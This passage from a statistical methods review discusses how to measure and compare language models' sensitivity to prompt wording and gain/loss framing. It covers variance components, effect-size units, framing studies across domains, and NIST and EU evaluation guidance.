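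An estimate of the average score can be precise even when the estimate of wording sensitivity is not. Researchers who want to know how far a change of template typically moves the score need to estimate σ²(phrasing). Suppose the observed variance between V phrasings is s², the phrasing effects are normally distributed, and there are enough items to make other noise negligible. The 95% confidence interval for σ²(phrasing) then runs from (V − 1)s²/χ²₀.₉₇₅ to (V − 1)s²/χ²₀.₀₂₅, where the χ² terms are quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with V − 1 degrees of freedom.

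| Phrasings | Interval for the variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Same for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

If five phrasings give a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the true value could be anywhere from 2.7 to 13. Adding items doesn't narrow this range, because there are still only five phrasings. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used a similar design, with five prompt variants and 500 examples for each. With the components in the example, that design would estimate the average score precisely (a standard error of 0.025) but leave sensitivity very uncertain.

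The item-by-phrasing component is easier to estimate precisely, and it has more influence on flip rates and other scores that track individual answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists, simulated three language models rating 120 short texts with four prompts and five runs of each combination. The estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The text-by-prompt interaction variance was almost the same, 0.052, but its interval was only 0.041 to 0.068, because every text contributed information about it. In the lorry example, 500 items, five phrasings and two repeats would give an interval of about 0.017 to 0.023 for the interaction. This still assumes that the five phrasings are typical of the rest.

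Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, which is reasonable for estimating an average score. Estimating the variance between phrasings appears to require at least 20, based on the table above. The tutorial's results can't establish either number because Kishore chose the variances used to generate the data.

*RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to calculate how many prompt variants are needed. Researchers choose a margin, such as one percentage point with 90% confidence, and test one reference model on 100 variants of the prompts. They then draw smaller samples from those 100 to find the smallest size at which both the average and the variance nearly always fall within the margin of the full set's values. Finally, they test every model on that many variants.

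On GPQA Diamond, the variance between prompt variants was 0.0003 for Grok-3, 0.0009 for GPT-4o and 0.0051 for DeepSeek-V3. By a normal approximation, n = 1.645²σ²/0.01², estimating the average to within a point takes about 8 variants for Grok-3, 24 for GPT-4o and 138 for DeepSeek-V3. The procedure itself always stops by 100 variants, because a sample of all 100 matches the full set exactly.

A margin of 0.01 is also far too loose for the variance. Lior and colleagues report no variance above 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would be within the margin. The recipe helps decide how many phrasings an average score needs, but it does not ensure a good estimate of sensitivity.

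Lior and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variants as the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and they suggest running pilots on small models, which cost less. That may work within a model family, but DeepSeek-V3's variance was five times that of Llama 3.3 70B, their reference model.

### Why published shares range from under 1% to half

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues score each item as right or wrong under every altered prompt and split the variance of these scores into two parts. They attribute the variance between items' average scores to difficulty and the average variance within items to the prompt. An item that a model gets right in nine versions out of ten has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and one it gets right in five has a variance of 0.25.

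The prompt's share was about half for most of the six open models, and over 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It was above half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

The alterations include paraphrases, typos, personas and padding, which means adding characters such as quotation marks before and after the prompt. Padding with quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Paraphrases lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, though GPT-5's fell by 4.6 to 5.7 points with each kind of paraphrase. Even where the average stayed steady, paraphrases may have changed many individual answers and so added to the variance.

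Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their estimate of the prompt's share includes any variation that would occur between repeats of the same prompt. They therefore describe that share as an upper bound.

The finding that one alteration changes the ranking in 63% of cases is for the six open models, and it counts a case even if only two neighbouring models swap places. For paraphrases without worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.89. Two such swaps among six models would give 0.89. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. The study had no repeats, so it can't show how often the order would have changed without any alteration.

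Messing divides up the variance of the average score instead. On MMLU, with 200 items, four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats, items accounted for about 80% of that variance. All the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%, or 6.1% when the statistical model was fitted in log-odds. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. The 2.7% applies to a score averaged over four prompts, and with only one prompt, the terms involving it would make up about 10%.

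A single faulty prompt can overturn this result. Messing excluded a fifth version, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%.

Messing's other main example is AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe replies. The items were fixed pairs of a question and a reply, and only the judges' instructions were reworded, so the results don't show how the tested models would respond to reworded questions. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but another 12.4% came from different judges reacting differently to the same change in instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, and disagreements between judges over particular items for 16.7%.

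The lorry example shows how the two approaches can produce such different shares from the same data. The table first uses the original phrasing component, 0.002, and then 0.00005, which is roughly the value that Messing's range of accuracies on MMLU implies. The other components stay the same.

| Variance being divided | Wording's share if σ²(phrasing) = 0.002 | Wording's share if σ²(phrasing) = 0.00005 |
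|---|---|---|
| Single scores from one run, counting all variation within an item as wording | 42% | 41% |
| Single scores, counting variation between repeats separately | 13% | 12% |
| Average over 500 items, one phrasing | 87% | 23% |
| Average over 500 items, ten phrasings | 49% | 4% |

In the right-hand column, Brittlebench's method would attribute 41% of the variance to wording, while Messing's would attribute 4% to it with ten phrasings. Both would be correct, because individual answers change often but the changes mostly cancel out in the average. The studies' results are therefore compatible, though we can't tell from their data how much of the gap comes from typos and padding. Papers should publish the variance components, since readers can calculate any of these shares from them but can't recover them from a share.

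### Creative tasks

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured the variation between repeats in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea, and a program counted the ideas.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
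|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For the number of ideas, repeats added eight times as much variance as prompts did.

The 36.4% for originality doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, because five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. A model that responds to such requests is following instructions. Only four prompts were minor edits of the basic one. Haase and colleagues also tested only one item, a plastic bottle, across all 12,000 replies, so their data can't show whether the same prompts would work as well for another item, such as a brick.

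### When repeats are worth paying for

Repeats add little precision to an average over many items, but researchers need some to separate noise from the item-by-phrasing interaction. Two per prompt are enough in principle if there are many items. Researchers also have to check that each repeat is a newly generated answer. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the models had stored earlier replies and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

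An estimate needs more repeats when the result for each prompt matters. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran safety prompts on Llama 3.1 8B 20 times each. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs agreed with it on 95%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the sampled runs were among the 20.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 50 repeats when estimating how often one prompt produces an unsafe reply. That is too few to rule out rare failures, because 50 safe replies in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

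Repeats also matter more when researchers compare two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in question difficulty then cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in such comparisons, noise from the models' sampling typically exceeded noise from the choice of questions.

### A pilot, then the full study

The variance components differ so much between tasks that no fixed number of phrasings suits every study. Messing recommends estimating these components in a small pilot. In that paper's examples, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance. A reasonable procedure for measuring wording sensitivity has six steps.

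1. Define the claim. Decide which phrasings count as equivalent, whether the result should extend to other judges, and how precise it must be. A study might aim for a standard error of 2 points for the average and an interval of known width for the phrasing variance.
2. Run every pilot item in every phrasing. Fifty items, ten checked phrasings and two repeats make 1,000 answers. If judge models code the answers, have several judges code the same ones.
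3. Look for faulty phrasings before calculating anything. If one wording produces many unreadable or cut-off replies, repair it or report it separately.
4. Estimate the components and their intervals with a mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method that treats each source as a random effect. It tolerates some missing answers: when Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings, no component changed by more than 0.001.
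5. Put the components into the variance formula and compare designs that cost the same. Plan with the upper end of the interval for phrasings as well as the estimate. In the lorry example, 500 items and ten phrasings give a standard error of 0.020, but if the true phrasing variance is 3.3 times the pilot's estimate, the error will be 0.030.
6. Collect the full data in batches until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out, as *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends for software tests. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) does something similar for repeats, using 64 initial runs to calculate how many more a chosen margin requires. The stopping rule should depend on the width of the interval. Stopping as soon as an effect becomes significant would produce too many false positives.

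## Can effect sizes be compared across models and subject areas?

Even a precise estimate of a framing effect needs a unit, and the choice of unit can decide which of two models looks more sensitive. Four units are common. For an answer with probability p₁ under one framing and p₂ under the other, they are:

- the percentage-point gap, p₁ − p₂
- the log-odds ratio, ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]
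- Cohen's h, 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large
- the share of variance, (p₁ − p₂)² / [4p̄(1 − p̄)], where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂, and both framings have the same number of answers

| Change | Points | Log-odds ratio | Cohen's h | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 23 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 5.6% |
| 95% to 98% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.7% |
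| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| 85% to 95% | 10 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 2.8% |

People who rely on a model's answers will care most about percentage points, because a shift from 95% to 98% changes few answers. Log-odds suit researchers who want to know how strongly wording affects the model, regardless of how consistently it already favors one answer. Cohen's h is a compromise between the two. It also stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, but less than log-odds do, and it can't exceed π. The share of variance has no sign, so it doesn't show which way the answers moved.

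### Six models choosing between a safe option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand provide good data for testing whether the unit matters. In November 2026 they gave six models four scenarios: a disease outbreak threatening 600 people, a financial risk to $600,000, a storm threatening 600 units of equipment and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In each, the safe option kept a third for certain, while the gamble kept everything or nothing. Two scenarios used gain wording and two used loss wording. The researchers also paraphrased each original twice and wrote one mirrored version of it, which swapped gain wording for loss wording or the reverse.

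Seven information cards gave further details about the options, and each model was allowed to open at most 0, 2, 3 or 4 of them before it chose. Thirty runs of each combination, at temperature 1 and with the options in random order, produced 11,519 usable choices.

The main comparison leaves out the paraphrases so that each topic counts once in each frame. The table shows the results without cards, from 120 runs per frame. The last three columns are calculated from the number of safe choices.

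| Model | Safe choices, gain v loss wording | Gap in points | Log-odds ratio | Cohen's h | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% v 5% | 79 | 4.5 | 1.87 | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% v 28% | 69 | 4.4 | 1.70 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% v 38% | 62 | 6.0 | 1.81 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% v 23% | 60 | 2.8 | 1.29 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 100% v 59% | 41 | 5.1 | 1.39 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% v 70% | 27 | 2.4 | 0.79 | 13% |

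GPT-4o-mini is more sensitive than GPT-4o in percentage points and share of variance, but less sensitive in log-odds and slightly less in Cohen's h. The measures disagree because GPT-4o-mini's answers moved through the middle of the scale, where a given change in log-odds produces the largest change in percentage points, while GPT-4o's answers started at 100%, where even a small fall means a large change in the odds. In Chandramouli and Gernand's own regression, which uses all the versions and adjusts for topic, GPT-4o is also more sensitive in log-odds (6.2 versus 4.1).

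### When a model always gives the same answer

GPT-4o chose the safe option in all 120 runs with gain wording. The odds are then 120 to 0, which is infinite, and ordinary logistic regression can't give a finite estimate. Firth's correction adds a penalty that keeps the estimate finite. In a simple comparison of two framings, it amounts to adding half an answer to each count. GPT-4o's odds become 120.5 to 0.5 with gain wording and 71.5 to 49.5 with loss wording, so the log-odds ratio is 5.1. (The table above uses the same correction for every model.)

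The corrected figure depends on the number of runs. If GPT-4o had chosen the safe option in all of 1,200 runs with gain wording, and the other percentage had stayed the same, the ratio would have been 7.4. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore advise readers to compare the signs and intervals of such estimates, not their sizes. The data do set a rough lower limit of 3.3 on GPT-4o's ratio, because a result of 120 out of 120 is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.5%. That limit is still above GPT-4o-mini's 2.8, so the reversal is plausible, but the size of the difference is unknown.

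A multilevel model is another way to keep estimates finite. It assumes that the log-odds for different scenarios or language models come from a common distribution, and it pulls extreme values towards the average. The estimate for GPT-4o would then depend partly on which other language models were in the study.

Log-odds ratios also depend on which variables a regression adjusts for. Suppose loss wording shifts the log-odds by 2 in each of two scenarios, from 88% to 50% in one and from 50% to 12% in the other. The average across the scenarios falls from 69% to 31%, a log-odds shift of only 1.6. This may partly explain why Chandramouli and Gernand's adjusted figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are larger than those in the table. Published odds ratios are comparable only if the studies made the same adjustments.

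### Deciding when an effect is small enough to ignore

To show that an effect is negligible, and not just statistically insignificant, researchers set a threshold in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Chandramouli and Gernand chose 10 points, after an initial 360 runs but before the other 11,160. They used three labels:

- "swayed", if the gap was at least 10 points in either direction and its 95% interval excluded zero
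- "within threshold", if the whole interval lay between −10 and +10
- "inconclusive" otherwise

This is somewhat stricter than the usual equivalence test, which uses a 90% interval.

All six models were swayed without cards. With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them. The exception was GPT-4o-mini's gap, which was 60 points without cards and 66 with four. Of the 18 gaps, ten still counted as swayed, six were inconclusive, and only two were within the threshold. One of those two was Qwen3's gap of 1.7 points with two cards, which rose to 10 points with four. The other was GPT-4.1's gap of 4.2 points with four cards. Its interval ran from 0.3 to 9.4, so the effect was probably real but small.

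Gaps fall below a percentage-point threshold more easily when answers are close to 100%. GPT-4.1's 4-point gap has a log-odds ratio of about 2.4, the same as Gemini's 27-point gap without cards. Gemini's gap fell to 7 points with four cards, but its adjusted log-odds ratio was 2.1 both with and without them. The cards may have masked the effect of the wording, since most of them counted against the gamble. A 10-point threshold is reasonable for judging whether users would notice an effect, but a gap below it doesn't show that the underlying effect has weakened.

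### Why the balanced and pooled comparisons differ

Chandramouli and Gernand had planned to pool all versions of the scenarios. Since only the original scenarios had paraphrases, pooling gives the originals three times the weight of the mirrored versions. With two cards, GPT-4.1's gap was close to 0 on the original scenarios and 22 points on the mirrored ones. Weighting the two equally gives an average gap of 11 points, which counts as swayed, but weighting them three to one gives about 5, which is within the threshold. Pooling also doubles the number of runs per frame, which narrows the interval.

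Nearly all of GPT-4.1's remaining gap came from one mirrored scenario, which said that "400 people will die for certain". With cards, the model chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs of that scenario, but in at least 89 of 90 runs of every other scenario. The model may have reacted to the mention of deaths or to familiar text, since the scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Readers need the results for each scenario to see that nearly all of the gap came from one of them, because neither average shows it.

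The weights also affect comparisons between models. Without cards, GPT-4o-mini has the fourth-largest gap in the balanced comparison and the second-largest in the pooled one.

### People as a reference scale

In the original disease problem, the share of people choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22%, a log-odds ratio of 2.2 and a Cohen's h of 1.05. Most human framing effects are smaller. Kühberger (1998), in *The influence of framing on risky decisions*, combined 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average Cohen's d of 0.31. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Steiger and Kühberger (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect*, raised this average to 0.52 after correcting for publication bias. They also found 0.56 in experiments published in 2016 and cite 0.60 from a large replication project.

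For a choice between two options, multiplying d by 1.81 gives an approximate log-odds ratio. If choices are split about evenly, the human values of d, from 0.31 to 0.60, correspond to gaps of roughly 14 to 27 percentage points. Gemini's gap was 27 points, at the top of that range, and the other five models had larger gaps. But Gemini's log-odds ratio converts to a d of 1.3, more than twice the highest human value, because its answers were near one end of the scale, where the same gap in points gives a larger log-odds ratio.

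These human averages are only a rough guide. Kühberger found that the effect varied greatly with the design of the experiment, so there is no single human value to compare a model against. Unlike repeated runs of one model, a sample of people also mixes firm, opposite opinions, and averaging over them shrinks the log-odds ratio, as in the example with two scenarios.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, who chose how many cards to open. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. They always saw the gain scenarios first and saw each topic with only one wording, so the 19-point gap reflects topic and order as well as wording.

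Comparing models with people directly requires giving both the same material. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, using 1,000 real texts that they reframed positively or negatively. All 11 models' responses correlated with people's at 0.52 or more. A correlation shows whether models and people react to the same texts, but not whether they react equally strongly. A model whose shifts were always half as large as people's would still correlate perfectly with them.

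### Are reasoning models immune?

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. They conclude that conversational models are highly sensitive to gain-loss framing, while models trained for mathematical reasoning are not. Chandramouli and Gernand cite this result as a reason to test only models that answer directly.

However, Ge and colleagues change the outcomes as well as the wording. In one pair, option A offers an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 and option B a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version replaces these gains with losses of the same size. By contrast, saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome. Ge and colleagues' consistency score is 1 minus the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|, where p is the share choosing A. A model therefore scores as consistent if it switches options when gains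 become losses.

| Way of choosing | Gain version | Loss version | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average payoff | A | B | 1 |
| Play safe with gains and gamble with losses | B | A | 1 |
| Always play safe | B | B | 0 |
| Always take the first option listed, here A | A | A | 0 |

The second row, the usual human pattern in the disease problem, gets a perfect score. This may help explain why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people were much less sensitive to framing than conversational models. The order of the options also strongly influenced the conversational models, which could lower their consistency even if they treated gains and losses alike. The score therefore can't show whether a model has the framing effect that Chandramouli and Gernand measured.

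Ge and colleagues' broader distinction between reasoning and conversational models has better support. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a pure payoff maximizer, while the correlations for the leading conversational models were below 0.5. The split also held when Ge and colleagues reworded the opening of the prompt in three ways for eight of the models. But in each of their pairs, one option has a higher average payoff, so a model can calculate which to choose. In the disease problem, the averages are equal, which leaves more room for wording to influence the choice.

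Kenneth Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested scenarios whose options had equal average outcomes. Verbal versions produced framing effects. When Payne restated the scenarios as pure mathematics, the reasoning model o3 every time answered that the options were equivalent, under both framings. So did GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Removing the words was enough to remove the effect, so the result doesn't show that reasoning protects a model from framing effects in verbal scenarios.

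Other kinds of wording effect persist in reasoning models. In Huang's study, more reasoning roughly halved GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency towards affirmative verdicts but didn't remove it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues found that asking Qwen2.5 7B to explain its reasoning before deciding raised its overall flip rate from 32.3% to 58.3%. With two options, unrelated answers would disagree about half the time, so this increase may come largely from the request to reason rather than the framing. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also differs from training it to reason. The safest conclusion is that reasoning training makes choices between gambles more consistent. Its effect on framings of identical outcomes still needs a direct test.

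### Law, finance, medicine and robotics

Framing QA (Kim, Bean and colleagues) tested nine open models on legal, financial and medical cases. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording. Wordings that favored the right option raised accuracy to between 70% and 90%, while those that favored a wrong one lowered it in seven of the nine models.

The gap between questions that simply named the right option and those that named a wrong one was smaller in the larger models of every family. It fell from 60 points in the smallest Gemma model to 34 in the largest, from 50 to 6 for Llama, from 60 to 19 for Mistral and from 36 to 15 for Phi. These comparisons are fair because the models had the same cases, wordings, scoring and settings.

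Comparing subject areas is much harder. Kim, Bean and colleagues report one combined result for law, finance and medicine. Of the 594 cases with yes/no questions, 294 are legal and only 100 are medical, so the average mostly reflects law and finance. The tasks also differ, since the financial categories are fixed while each medical case has its own set of possible diagnoses, chosen because they are easy to confuse.

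The yes/no and multiple-choice results aren't directly comparable either, even when the percentages look alike. Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.0% on yes/no questions and 58.8% on multiple choice, but guessing would score 50% and 25%. Subtracting the guessing rate from each score, then dividing by the difference between 100% and the guessing rate, gives 22% for yes/no and 45% for multiple choice.

Strict accuracy falls as versions are added, and the number of versions differs by type of case. Yes/no cases average about 63 versions, multiple-choice cases about 33, and robotics cases have 7. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would have a strict accuracy of 4%, 19% and 70% respectively. In practice, errors cluster in particular cases, which raises these figures but doesn't make them comparable.

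Kim, Bean and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 mini on robotics, measuring how much of each household task a simulated robot completed. Wordings that favored the right action led to 55% completion and misleading ones to 52%. This gap looks small beside those for text, but the text gaps varied so much between models that the reason might be GPT-4.1 mini rather than the robotics tasks. Some misleading instructions also contradict themselves, such as one that begins "For clearing the table" and then tells the robot to put candles on it.

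Comparisons within robotics are more reliable because the model and the measure stay the same. Misleading wording lowered completion by 7 points for instructions about where things should go and by 5 points for instructions about the order of actions. For instructions with neither constraint, completion was 1 point higher with misleading wording.

### Moral, medical and legal decisions

Hwang, Kim and colleagues report results on the FRAGILE benchmark separately for each subject area, along with a paraphrase baseline. The table averages results across the study's three main models. "Excess" is the flip rate for the framing minus the flip rate for paraphrases, in percentage points.

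| Area | Value framing | Excess | Time framing | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 38.0% | 24.7 | 15.8% | 1.8 |
| Medical triage | 50.3% | 20.8 | 63.3% | 37.3 |
| Supreme Court cases | 43.5% | 22.5 | 24.6% | 5.0 |
| Conflicting roles | 43.5% | 19.0 | 30.2% | 5.8 |

With value framing, medicine has the highest raw flip rate and moral dilemmas the lowest. After subtracting the paraphrase rate, moral dilemmas have the highest rate, because paraphrasing alone changed many of the medical answers. With time framing, medicine has by far the highest rate with or without the subtraction. This may be partly because words such as "immediately" can sound like medical information when the task is to decide which patient to treat first. The two medical results also come from different datasets, so they don't show that time framing affects medical answers more than value framing does.

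Hwang, Kim and colleagues recorded each model's original choice and then framed the scenario or options to favor the other one, so models that began with different choices received different texts.

A model's flip rate also depends on how firm its original choices were. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models with more answers between 40% and 60% generally flipped more often. Exceptions included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which had firm original preferences but often reversed them when the scenario became more emotional or stressed consequences.

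Published averages also need checking. The conference abstract *FRAGILE* reports an average flip rate of 28.6% across models, but that is the rate for Llama 3.1 8B alone. Mistral's rate was 21.9% and Qwen's was 32.3%, so the average of the three is 27.6%.

### Advice and fairness

The answer options can change the size of an effect as much as the subject can. In the main test by Zhang and colleagues, seven models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Switching from success to failure wording changed the answer in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%). Of these, 1,301 changed from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". At most 171 cases (2.6% of the total) could have been direct reversals between "yes" and "no". Chandramouli and Gernand offered no middle answer, so their gaps of 27 to 79 points don't show that choices between gambles are more sensitive to framing than advice is.

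Fairness studies also measure the effects of phrasing in different units. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) compared positive and negative framings using three tests. One gives a score for stereotyped answers, another gives the percentage of harmful replies, and the third gives a difference in log-odds between demographic groups. Llama 3.2 3B's stereotype score for disability was 41 points higher with negative wording, while its rate of harmful replies was 5 percentage points higher with positive wording. These two differences cannot be meaningfully averaged, even after conversion.

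Even within the stereotype test, a model's sensitivity to framing in one area didn't reliably predict its sensitivity in another. Lim and colleagues report framing gaps for eight models. If we rank the models by the size of the gap, the rankings for gender and race correlate at 0.69. The ranking for disability barely correlates with either (0.07 and 0.10). Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but these results give little support to the idea that a model has one general level of sensitivity to framing.

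### What a fair comparison requires

To compare two models, researchers need to give both the same items, wordings and answer options, and code the replies by the same rules. They also need to use the same settings, including how they combine repeated answers. Suppose a model chooses an option 60% of the time under one framing and 40% under the other. The gap is 20 points if researchers count single answers, but 47 points if they take the majority of ten answers and split ties evenly. Chandramouli and Gernand counted single answers, while Hwang, Kim and colleagues used majorities of ten, so their percentages would differ even for identical models and questions.

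Comparing models also requires a paraphrase baseline for each model on the same items, and a claim that one model is more sensitive requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two effects. The gap is 62 points for GPT-4.1 and 60 for GPT-4o-mini, a difference of about 2 points with an interval of roughly −12 to +15. That interval covers only the variation between repeats. Because there are only four scenarios, the uncertainty about how the models would compare on new scenarios is greater.

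Different subject areas can't share items, so researchers should keep everything else as similar as possible: the models, the type of task, the number of options, the kinds of framing and how close the original answers are to a tie. They should report results for each area before any average, and say how the average is weighted. Suppose framing lowered accuracy by 2 points each in law and finance and by 20 in medicine. The average loss would be 5 points if weighted by Framing QA's mix of yes/no cases and 8 if weighted equally, and a doctor who saw only one of these averages wouldn't know about the 20-point loss in medicine.

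No single unit suits every purpose, so researchers should publish the share of each coded answer for every item and wording. Readers can then calculate any of the four units, which they can't do from a flip rate or an odds ratio alone.

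## What do existing standards require, and how can a score be gamed?

Governments have begun to publish guidance on how to test language models, but most of it is voluntary. A measure of wording sensitivity will spread faster if evaluators have to use it. Developers also have a reason to improve any score that regulators or customers look at.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions like them. Generalised accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised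 accuracy.

NIST estimates generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, which it tried on results from 22 language models. In its simplest form, a model of this kind sets

log-odds of a right answer = a − dᵢ,

where a is the language model's ability and dᵢ the difficulty of question i. A study of wording could add two terms for phrasing j:

log-odds of a right answer = a − dᵢ + fⱼ + gᵢⱼ.

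Here fⱼ is the phrasing's effect on every question, and gᵢⱼ is the item-by-phrasing interaction. NIST's distinction, when applied to phrasings, is the same as the earlier one between fixed and random sources of variation.

NIST also splits the variance in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but they answered the same question more consistently when it was about a simple table than when it was about whether an argument was valid. If each question had several wordings and the analysis had no term for wording, this inconsistency would mix sampling noise with wording sensitivity.

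A second NIST document, AI 800-2, covers how to run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses prompt sensitivity and warns that changes in prompt format "may introduce random or systematic variations". The Princeton researchers asked NIST to also recommend testing with equivalent rephrasings. They had tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when a request was worded differently.

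The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that test AI, and its members are nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to run each item several times, but not to word it in several ways. This is probably because it focuses on capability, meaning what a model can do under good conditions. When measuring capability, evaluators may adjust the prompt to suit each model, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do. The guidance doesn't cover tests of how models tend to behave, which would include most of the work on gambles and moral dilemmas.

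CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act is binding but that its code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to comply. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that results carry over to real use. It also requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists prompt engineering as one such method.

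A developer could meet the requirements on reproducibility and prompt engineering with one well-chosen prompt. External validity is a better reason to test several phrasings, since users word the same request differently. But Elkins and Chun note that the AI Act and NIST's risk management framework call for testing in context without specifying how to test sensitivity to framing.

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none reports how much variance comes from the prompt. One of the ten is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the study. AILuminate's first version used several judge models, and later versions use a single evaluator that MLCommons trained.

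### Do fixed thresholds fit regulatory categories?

Elkins and Chun's Syntactic Variation Index measures the spread in endorsement across four framings. They call a score below 0.2 robust, a score from 0.2 to 0.5 moderate, and anything higher highly fragile. They describe these thresholds as "aligned to regulatory risk categories", but they also call them descriptive bins and say that checking compliance with any law was beyond the scope of their work. The AI Act sorts systems mainly by their use, so no range of scores corresponds to one of its categories.

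The number of framings and repeats also affects which category a model falls into. Suppose framing has no effect on a model, and it has a 50% chance of endorsing an action under every framing. With four framings and 30 repeats of each, as in Elkins and Chun's study, its score for a scenario would still reach 0.2, high enough to count as moderately fragile, about 49% of the time.

The same score can also matter more in some uses than in others. A 10-point shift is harmless in a chatbot's film recommendations but can hurt patients when the chatbot decides who goes to hospital. In August 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft framework for evaluations that organisations can adapt to their own uses. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

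Thresholds make more sense within one organisation. An organisation that uses the same items, wordings and number of repeats each time can check whether a new version of a model is more sensitive to phrasing than the last. Elkins and Chun also suggest this use, and give a score below 0.3 as a possible condition for release.

### Software tools

Researchers have released two reusable tools: the Python package cfprompt, which accompanies *Compared to What?*, and Brittlebench, from Romanou and colleagues. Brittlebench works with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program that supplies a benchmark's questions, runs them on a model and scores the answers. Brittlebench alters the questions before they reach the model.

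| Tool | What it does | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
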